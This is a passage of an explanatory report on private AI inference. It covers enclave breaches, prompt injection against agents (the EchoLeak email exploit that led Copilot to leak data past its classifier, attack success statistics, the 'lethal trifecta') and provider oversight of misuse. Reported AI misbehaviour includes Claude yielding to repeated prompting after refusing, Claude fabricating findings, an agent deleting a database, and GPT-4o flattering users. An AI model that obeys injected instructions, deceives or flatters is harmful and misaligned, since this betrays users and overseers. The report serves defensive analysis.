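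NEAR AI says it now examines the inference software and the services around the enclave as rigorously as the enclave itself. This is sensible, but it suggests that the company paid less attention to the software and services before.

### Phala: protection that was switched off

Phala sells only enclave-based inference. Miller reports that the server breached in November was running in a developer bypass mode, so the enclave was not protecting it. The attackers got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Miller concludes that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft.

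Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases in which customers' requests passed through Phala software left in a bypass mode.

A client that checks attestation should refuse a server without a working enclave. But much of Phala's traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, came through OpenRouter until November 11, and none has since. Customers who use a router probably can't check the enclave themselves, because the router makes the connection to it. They have to trust that the router does the check or that nobody has switched the protection off.

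Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that on June 1 an attacker used a bug in the company's management interface to change other customers' confidential virtual machines, adding a script that ran before the customers' own software. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the script may have read decrypted settings, which often include passwords and keys. The company fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and advised affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

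In both cases the attackers went through systems that Phala used to manage or monitor its enclaves. Such systems often have broad privileges and may not appear in an attestation report.

### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice is a gateway that forwards requests to enclaves at other providers. In November a security researcher known as KTibow showed that Venice could read conversations even though it offers end-to-end encryption, which should prevent that.

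When a client sends an encrypted prompt, it includes a public key that the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. In Venice's system, this key was outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's own server handled it on every request. A dishonest employee, or an intruder on that server, could have replaced it with their own key and read the answers. KTibow says the weakness could also expose earlier parts of the conversation.

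The client's attestation checks can all succeed here because they only establish which key belongs to the enclave. A secure design also has to let the enclave verify which key belongs to the client.

Miller says someone could have exploited this weakness, but doesn't report that anyone did. Volunteers had reviewed the relevant code four times since March without noticing the weakness. One review was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, a developer who had built a tool for encrypting requests to Venice.

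### Who checks the smaller providers

Meta commissioned professional audits of its enclave system, and Apple pays researchers who find serious flaws in its own. The smaller providers have had very little scrutiny of either kind. Miller knows of no bug bounty program that covers their enclave services and only one professional audit of the software they rely on, which the security company zkSecurity carried out on dstack in 2025.

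Volunteers do most of the checking instead, using the public source code and the attestation evidence. One of them, a company called teemoon that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has published a review of every version of NEAR AI's software since July. It pointed out in August that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy separated them from outside requests. But it missed the function that could run an attacker's code and the flaw in the proxy.

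The missing password was therefore public knowledge about three months before the break-in, and setting one would probably have blocked the attack. A more skilled reviewer might have found the other flaws, but NEAR AI also needed someone whose job was to read the reviews and act on them. A bug bounty program helps with this because the company has to assess each report to decide whether to pay for it.

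Open code also lets attackers look for flaws, and Miller notes that many recent attacks on inference providers were AI-assisted. Professional audits wouldn't find everything either, as the empty check in Apple's published code shows. But an audit has an agreed scope and enough paid time to cover it, whereas four volunteers may all skip the same dull parts of a program.

### What an attacker needs, with and without an enclave

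None of the November cases shows that a host's staff read data through a working enclave. At Phala the enclave wasn't protecting the breached server, and at NEAR AI the attacker came in through the software. NEAR AI's code and settings were public, so after the break-in Miller and teemoon could work out what had gone wrong without relying only on the company's account. Customers of the unnamed hosting providers in the Dragos study couldn't do this.

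How much an enclave raises an attacker's costs depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | To read requests on an ordinary server | To read requests in a properly used enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Host's administrator, working remotely | Administrator access | An unfixed flaw in the platform, such as Mior |
| Technician who also controls the server's software | Administrator access | An interposer and a few minutes at the machine |
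| Intruder where requests enter the provider's systems | Access to the front-end server | A flaw in the enclave or its software, because the requests are still encrypted |
| Intruder who exploits the model server | One usable flaw | One usable flaw |
| Dishonest provider | Nothing extra | A stolen attestation key, or clients that don't check |

An interposer is cheap, but someone has to install it deliberately, which may leave evidence in the machine and on the data centre's cameras. An administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory from a desk, possibly by accident while looking for a fault. An attack like Mior reduces an enclave's protection to roughly that of an ordinary virtual machine, whose users already have to trust the host.

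An enclave doesn't make a flaw in the model server harder to exploit. So a large provider with ordinary servers and a strong security team may protect the Berlin claim from outside intruders better than a small enclave provider whose code no professional has examined. The small provider may still protect it better from its own staff.

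## What placement cannot fix: tools, outside services and hostile content

The Berlin claim has to leave even a flawless enclave, because the assistant's job is to send it to the finance system. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this argument in June 2026, the day after Apple announced the new Siri. He expects private inference to keep out the company that runs the model, but that company is only a small part of the problem once an agent acts for its user.

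### A business dinner for six

Green imagines an agent that plans a business dinner for six people. It reads the user's messages to find out when the guests are free, and learns that one of them, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. It then looks for a suitable restaurant with a free table, books it and invites everyone. Private inference protects the data while the agent reads and reasons, but the agent has to send data to other companies and people to search, book and invite.

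The most convenient way to search may be the worst for privacy. The agent could send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful public model and ask for a restaurant that suits them all. In Green's example, the user's messages also reveal that Mike is having an affair, and an enclave does not stop the agent from including that in the query.

How much of this is unavoidable depends on the step.

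| Step | What has to go out | What a careless agent might add | How to send less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a date | Possible dates, to guests whose plans are unknown | Why another guest can't come | Use what earlier messages already show |
| Choose a restaurant | A district and a date, to a search service | Names, allergies, the purpose of the dinner | Fetch several menus and check them privately |
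| Book a table | A name, a time and the number of people, to the restaurant | The guest list | Fill in a fixed form |
| Invite the guests | Time and place, to the guests and their mail services | Notes about other guests | Let the user read the invitation first |

The second column is roughly what a human assistant would say on the phone. The restaurant may also need to know about the allergy, but the search service doesn't. The task itself therefore requires disclosing fairly little, and most of the damage in Green's example comes from how the agent writes its queries.

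That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company that designs the agent may also run the search service and sell advertising, and would then profit from detailed queries. Green points out that a helpful private agent and an advertising tool might differ only in their instructions and a little extra training. A public log of the server software could expose a change in the instructions, if the measurement covers them, but few people could tell from a model's weights that it had been trained to overshare.

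Green concludes that protection against a badly designed agent has to come from law, politics and companies' incentives, if it exists at all. This seems right about cryptography but too pessimistic about ordinary software. A harness that sends the search service only a district, a date and a number of people can't reveal the affair, whatever the model writes.

### Do Apple's agents have internet access?

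Green assumes that a useful agent has to search the web. One reader replied that Apple's agents can't reach the public internet, and that their knowledge of the world comes from an index Apple builds by copying web pages in advance. The reader wasn't sure how such an agent could book a table, but guessed that it might hand the job to apps on the phone.

Apple's documents fit only part of this account. The reader had claimed that the phone did all of this work, but PCC Agent coordinates tool calls in the cloud. This doesn't show that the agents can open web pages, since a tool call might go only to an app on the phone.

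If the reader is right, Apple's design avoids sending the query with thirty facts, at least to an outside search service. A booking app would receive the few details it needs, but its maker would still learn who is eating where. Hostile text could still reach the agent through a guest's message or a web page that Apple had copied into the index.

### Instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and outside text such as an incoming email as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Simon Willison, a software developer, named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

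Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

The expense assistant meets all three conditions. It reads the employee's mail, anyone can email the employee, and the assistant can submit claims. The third condition is easy to meet by accident, because even loading an image from a website can pass data to the site's owner in the image's URL.

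Hostile content can attack an agent wherever its model runs. The attacker's text arrives through a channel the user opened on purpose, so encryption delivers it intact and an enclave running exactly the approved code will process it. Forough and colleagues place external tools and services outside the enclave's boundary, or only partly within it, even when the model, memory and credentials are all inside.

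Many companies sell filters that look for injected instructions, and Willison is suspicious of claims that they catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who sent 20 differently worded emails would get at least one past the filter 64% of the time. The model might still ignore the injected instructions, but the filter alone is weak protection against someone who keeps trying.

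### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider could steal data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot read the email along with the company's data, followed the email's hidden instructions, and put private information into a web address that led to the attacker.

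The email had to get past several protections, including a prompt-injection classifier and a feature that removes suspicious links, but the attacker never had to break into a server or steal a password. Copilot read mail, looked up related information and wrote an answer, as it was built to do. An enclave around the model would have made no difference, and a local assistant with the same access to mail and the web could have had the same flaw.

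According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Copilot's default settings had left users exposed, but that Microsoft said no attacker had obtained customers' data. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a theft was possible, and the four months Microsoft took to fix it suggest that the problem was hard to solve even for the company that controlled the whole service.

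### How often injection succeeds now

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was fooled at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

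The security company Gray Swan, which organises such competitions, turned the most transferable attacks into a benchmark of 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or moving money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
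|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most of the other models | | | 24% to 53% |

Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models ran without their extra protections against injection. Fable 5.1 is one version old, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

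An attack success rate of 0.1% is still a problem because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower, because most attackers don't have attacks as good as Gray Swan's. It could also be higher for someone who tailors an attack to one product.

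Results also become outdated quickly. On an earlier version of the benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate is 4.8% on the newer version, which has 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The type of task also matters. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in scenarios where the agent controlled a computer through its screen, where the failure rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% when the agent called tools directly. An expense assistant that submits claims through direct tool calls is therefore probably safer than one that clicks through the finance system's web pages.

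### Small local models and large cloud ones

Placement affects injection indirectly, because it limits which model the user can run. Developers and testers mostly publish results for large cloud models, so there is little direct evidence about models that fit on a laptop. Gray Swan's comparison included Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has a version with 27 billion weights that runs on a good personal computer. Its attack success rate after 15 attempts was at least 9.2%, since no model from outside Anthropic had a lower rate. But Qwen's result excludes the screen-control scenarios and may come from a larger version.

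A larger model can be more vulnerable to prompt injection than a smaller one. In tests of screen control summarised in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The rate for the later Mythos Preview was 0.43%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did best among the other developers' models in Gray Swan's test, belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line. Training against these attacks seems to matter at least as much as size, and a developer could in principle train a small local model just as carefully.

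The cloud also has an advantage for now because large providers put further checks around the model. In many of its products, Anthropic inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and in Claude Code a second classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. An attacker has to get past both, while someone running a model at home has neither unless their harness supplies them. But these checks offer limited protection. When attackers had 200 tries at Opus 4.6 on screen tasks, safeguards lowered their success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, VentureBeat reported in February 2026.

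Anyone can also download an open-weight model and try attacks on it in private. A provider might notice a customer who makes hundreds of failed attempts against its cloud model, but nobody else sees the attempts on an attacker's own computer. The attacker still has to guess which harness and tools the victim uses.

Moving the expense assistant from a leading cloud model to a small local one probably makes it easier to hijack by email, but no provider can then read the hotel bill. The relative importance of these risks depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can move money, injection may well be the larger risk.

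### A hijacked agent on a laptop and in its own workspace

The harness's location determines what a hijacked agent can reach. An agent with full access to a laptop can do almost anything its user can, as the OpenClaw cases showed. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which over 75% of hostile commands ran successfully on agents without isolation.

OpenAI's dots, launched on September 29, 2026, are always-on assistants inside ChatGPT that each run on their own virtual Linux computer in the cloud. According to Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, a dot has access to nothing else at first and asks for permission as tasks require it. OpenAI also promises that users can set their own rules and that a separate check will take place before a dot acts (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

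| What a hijacked agent could reach | Agent with full access to a laptop | Dot with no laptop connected |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the user can open | Files in its workspace and connected apps |
| Keys and passwords stored on the laptop | Most of them | None |
| Other devices on the home or office network | Often | Normally none |
| Mail and other connected apps | Whatever the user has connected | The same |
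| Websites that need a login | Those the user's browser is logged in to | Those the user has approved, until the login expires |

The separate computer protects the laptop but not the employee's accounts. A dot with access to their mail and the finance system could leak the same receipts and file the same false claim as an agent on the laptop. Dots connect to over 4,000 apps, so a dot can have many accounts to misuse.

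When the user isn't working with a dot, it reads connected apps to find useful things to do. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, reports that it uses read-only tools for this. That should prevent a hostile email from causing the dot to change anything in those apps while nobody is watching. But reading the email still puts the attacker's text into the dot's input, where it might influence later work.

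Users can also weaken the separation. Voorhees could let the dot use a Mac alongside its own computer. Since December 2, dots have also been able to log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords that come from the password manager 1Password. But the dot stays logged in afterwards, so a hijacked dot could use the account without learning the password.

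A dot's workspace is also on an ordinary cloud service, so OpenAI handles data that a fully local agent would keep at home. People who want the isolation without sending this data to OpenAI can put a local agent in a virtual machine or on a spare computer. OpenAI isolates the persistent agents it runs internally, has their actions reviewed separately and gives them their own identities. An agent with its own account is easier to stop because an administrator can block it without locking out the employee it works for.

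### Defences that work in any placement

#### Narrow permissions

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps the refunds. Developers who take the same approach assume that somebody will eventually fool the agent, so they limit what can happen as a result.

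Removing a permission helps most when it stops an agent from meeting all three of Willison's conditions. An agent that summarises newsletters doesn't need the user's private mail, and one that sorts private mail may not need to send any. Users can give these jobs to separate agents, provided the agents don't share memory or pass text to one another. Willison considers avoiding the combination of all three conditions the only safe course for people who assemble their own tools. This is inconvenient, because much of an agent's value comes from that combination.

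Safe default permissions for agents would probably protect more people than good advice to users. Willison doubts that the average person ever learned to avoid computer viruses, and notes that phones have done better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

#### Limits on outgoing traffic

Filters on incoming text struggle with well-written attacks. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It claimed the assistant was authorised to send an employee's name and address to a compliance system, and the attack worked half the time in testing. Detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

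It can be easier to check what an agent sends out than what it takes in. ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism checks whether a request to an outside site contains information from the conversation. If it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request. Willison says companies fixed almost all of the dozens of earlier data leaks he collected, usually by closing the route by which data left.

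A stricter harness can allow connections only to a short list of addresses. The expense assistant might need just the mail service, the finance system and the model. This list would stop it from sending receipts to an attacker's website. But because the list includes the mail service, a hijacked assistant could still email the receipts if it has permission to send mail.

#### Confirmation by the user

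Asking the user before each risky action works only if the user reads the question. If the requests annoy users so much that they turn them off, users can end up less safe than with a weaker safeguard they would have kept. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that frequent requests frustrated users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some switched to a mode with no restrictions.

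Their alternative lets the agent act freely inside a sandbox and sends actions that cross its boundary to a second agent for review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed the boundary. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three, which is few enough for the user to read each one carefully. But the reviewer is also a model, and the researchers say only that it catches many of the actions a person would want to stop.

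For the Berlin claim, the employee could let the assistant search for receipts without asking for approval, and confirm only the final amount and the receiving account. The harness should take both from the tool call, not from the model's summary, because a hijacked model could describe a false claim as correct.

#### Switching off web access

The bluntest defence is to cut off the web while the agent handles private data. Green mentions a lockdown mode that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which restricts ChatGPT's web searches because a search could leak sensitive documents. Cutting off the web also keeps out hostile web pages, but not hostile emails or files. An agent without web access could still compare six people's calendars and draft the invitations, but the user would have to find the restaurant.

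## What a provider can notice and stop

Narrow permissions and confirmation questions protect an honest employee from an attacker. They don't help if the employee wants the assistant to forge a hotel bill, because the employee will approve it. Somebody else has to notice the forgery, and with a cloud model that could be the provider.

### Six powers

A provider can oversee the use of its model in several ways, and some choices about where the model runs remove only some of them. The provider can screen each request as it arrives, usually with a classifier trained to recognise dangerous content. It can also link requests over time and across accounts. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, explains that some misuse shows only across many requests. Staff can review what the software flags, and the provider can then suspend the account or inform victims and the police.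 It can also change or withdraw the model.

| Power | Ordinary cloud | Enclave in the cloud | Proprietary model on a customer's hardware | Open-weight model on the user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen each request | Yes | Only with a check inside the enclave | Only with a check in the approved software | No |
| Link requests | Yes, while it keeps records | Only if the enclave's code does this | Only if the approved software does this | No |
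| Have staff review them | Yes | Only if the design releases flagged requests | Only if the customer shares them | No |
| Suspend the user | Yes | Yes, but with less evidence | Yes, by not renewing the decryption key | No |
| Change or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, once clients accept the new measurement | Yes, through the key | Only for future downloads |
| Inform victims or authorities | Yes | Only about what it learns | Only about what it learns | Only if it hears from someone else |

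The ordinary cloud column also applies when the harness runs on a laptop and calls a cloud model. A developer can keep these powers even when another company hosts its model. Anthropic's rules for its most capable models also apply on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Training can also make models refuse harmful requests. This works wherever the model runs until someone trains the refusal behavior away, but a refusal on a private laptop doesn't alert anyone.

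### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the agent did 80% to 90% of the work.

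Each task looked legitimate by itself. The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers, so a provider that could only screen requests one at a time might have missed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Its oversight didn't prevent them, but Anthropic could tell the victims what had happened. The report doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't work out how long it ran unnoticed.

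If the attackers had used an open-weight model on their own servers, no provider would have seen the requests. The targets' security staff could still have spotted the intrusions on their own networks.

### Cases from 2026

The Mali case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how the place where a system runs can limit the effect of a ban. A customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number, and the customer had the warrant requirement removed from that feature.

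Anthropic banned the account, which ended the customer's use of Claude for design and programming. But the ban didn't affect the finished platform, because it runs local models on local hardware.

Other cases in the same report show oversight working late or only partly:

- Criminals used a key stolen from one of Anthropic's customers for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Suspending a stolen key stops the thief but also cuts off its owner.
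- Claude refused a request from a user linked to Chinese security organs, then gave in on further prompting. In a related case it complied over many sessions, and no safeguard intervened.
- Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project. The operation was already supplying a radio station with daily content.

Anthropic acted earlier against a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles but had few real readers. A model provider can see people preparing such an operation, whereas a social network usually sees it only once its posts are circulating.

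A user who is refused or banned may go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help in October 2025 with a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The posts OpenAI could find had attracted almost no viewers.

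### How much the threat reports prove

Providers catch a lot of misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Neither figure shows what share of misuse the companies catch, because nobody knows how much they miss.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so they aren't typical. A dramatic case can make a company look vigilant and technically advanced, so some caution is warranted. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic's statements can't be verified.

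That complaint is only partly fair. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation, and OpenAI matched some of its user's claims to public posts. But outsiders can't check the prompts, and much of the evidence about harm comes from what the offenders typed. OpenAI says it could not verify how much money the scammers in its report had taken.

### A ban without a call to the police

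In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not inform the police. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police allege that the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

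O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had not referred the account because reviewers had not found a credible and imminent plan, which was its threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. After the suspect's name became public, the company discovered a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

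Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. But OpenAI had already done the difficult part by picking out one account out of hundreds of millions. A provider that can't read prompts would have had no account to refer.

### What developers lose when they release weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with them. Users control the model's instructions and can train away its refusals. SentinelLABS found servers set up to ignore safety rules, but only because their owners had left them open to the internet.

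The developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to flatter users (arcanistzed, *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*). OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model. If people had downloaded the model instead, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked them to switch. The old files would have kept working, including any smaller copies that volunteers had made.

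Open weights also limit how long provider oversight can contain a new ability. If Barry's estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cyber-security holds, a hacking ability that only closed models have in December 2026 will be available in open models by about July 2027, and people will be able to use it without any provider watching. Providers and their customers could use those months to fix the flaws that the strongest models find.

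Many criminals don't need the strongest models. With one exception, the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos. The exception was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Known misuse of local models

The most famous example is PromptLock, which the security company ESET (2025) announced as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The program, which turned out not to be criminal, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama to write code for searching, copying and encrypting files.

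ESET had found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but hadn't seen it in any real attack. Two days after the announcement, the company learned that PromptLock was a university research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack. Because the model ran locally, OpenAI had no requests to monitor.

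NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google has since found attackers using malware that relies on language models. This doesn't show that the models ran locally, since malware can also call a cloud model.

The providers' reports contain better evidence of harmful local use. Mali's surveillance platform runs on local models. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described influence operations that used DeepSeek and Qwen models on local hardware. The user also claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province. OpenAI couldn't confirm these claims.

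Anthropic and OpenAI learned of both because the people involved also used a hosted model. A group that used only local models would not appear in either company's records, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such use is rare. Nobody has a reliable count.

### The agent's own mistakes

An honest user's agent can also do harm, and catching its mistakes is a different job from catching a dishonest user. Even the attackers in the 2025 campaign had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work.

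A provider would struggle to catch most such mistakes, even when it can read everything. If the expense assistant claims the same taxi fare twice, the second request looks like any other claim, and only the employee knows how many rides they took. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, too fast for anyone at the provider to step in. The provider's main advantage is that it can notice the same fault across many customers and correct the model for all of them.

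When the provider can't see the agent's work, the user or the employer has to check it. An employer can keep the harness's records on a separate machine, limit the values in tool calls and have a second agent review risky actions. The finance department can compare each claim with its receipts. These checks work under every placement because they need access to the harness or the finance system, not the provider's records.

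An individual running a local agent has to do all this alone, and few people will read a log every day. It is more realistic to have the agent ask for confirmation before irreversible actions.

An employer's checks might also catch the employee with the forged hotel bill. An employer that runs such checks takes over part of the provider's oversight and, like the provider, can see what its staff ask their assistants.

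### The case against provider oversight

A provider must be able to examine everyone's expense claims to find one forged hotel bill. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) sees little difference between chatbot prompts and search queries, emails or text messages, and argues that the same privacy safeguards should apply. Critics of an earlier Canadian proposal warned that a duty to monitor users and report them quickly would lead companies to report too much and watch lawful speech.

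After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government faced pressure to make such reporting compulsory. In June 2026, it introduced a bill that also covers AI chatbots (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a new commission to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the federal police of a risk of death or serious injury. The commission would have to take privacy into account, and services generally wouldn't have to search for harmful content. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for contacting the police, if they have any. Geist prefers this disclosure requirement to a duty to report.

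The rules may still become stricter. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised action in the autumn, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). It wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or another one. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group, objects to a separate bill that could make providers keep metadata and build in ways to disclose information to the police.

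Providers will also suspend some innocent people. A security tester with a client's permission sends many of the same requests as an attacker. If a service with 500 million users wrongly suspended one in 100,000, it would suspend 5,000 people. Those who relied on an agent for daily work could lose its memory and scheduled tasks along with their accounts.

Hostile people can also try to get someone else's account suspended. The user in OpenAI's report claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo, and that X had restricted Hui's account as a result. The account was restricted when OpenAI checked in November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why. An AI provider that acts on outside complaints could face similar campaigns.

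Matthew Green also worries that governments will use people's agents to report on them. An agent that reads someone's messages and files could recognise tax fraud or many other crimes, and because it can also send messages, it could report them. As with Green's advertising tool, making an agent do this might take little more than new instructions.

Britain can already use secret technical capability notices to order companies to change their systems. In the United States, the constitutional limit on searches applies to the government, not private companies, so a company could have its agents report crimes to it and then pass the serious ones to the police. In 2021, Apple proposed a similar system to detect images of child sexual abuse among photos, but later abandoned it.

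An enclave wouldn't prevent this, because the reporting function could be part of the approved code. A government would have a harder time reaching a user who runs an open-weight model with a harness they control, because there is no provider it could order to change the agent.

Defenders of open weights argue that independence from providers is itself a security benefit. Someone with their own copy of a model doesn't depend on a provider's staff or government, or on its decision to keep the model available. Independent researchers can also search the weights for backdoors, which they can't do with a closed model.

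This argument is strongest for people who have reason to fear their own government, such as journalists and opposition politicians in Mali. But Mali's intelligence service benefits from the same independence, because no provider can switch off the models in its surveillance platform.

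## Detecting misuse without reading the data

Some serious misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. To do that, a provider has to keep data that many customers want deleted. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system to compare requests over time without letting the company's own staff read them.

### Why checking one request is not enough

Two conversations could each be ordinary work but together might point to an attack. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

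Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. The repetition is clearer evidence of an attack than any single version.

An agent's harness resends most of the conversation at every step, so a check on one request covers much of that session, but not other sessions or accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

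A system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The companies could choose only what to keep and who could read it.

### From Anthropic's logs to the customer's storage

Anthropic at first kept the data itself. From June 9, 2026, it stored every prompt and output of its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Businesses with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they wanted to use these models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

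By default, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled route, for example after software had flagged it. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Many businesses still objected to the retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't follow.

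OpenAI didn't adopt Anthropic's retention requirement. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) and said that business customers could keep zero data retention (ZDR). The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required data themselves. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the copy would still be mandatory even if it were stored elsewhere.

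Anthropic announced the plan, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes consultations with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks.

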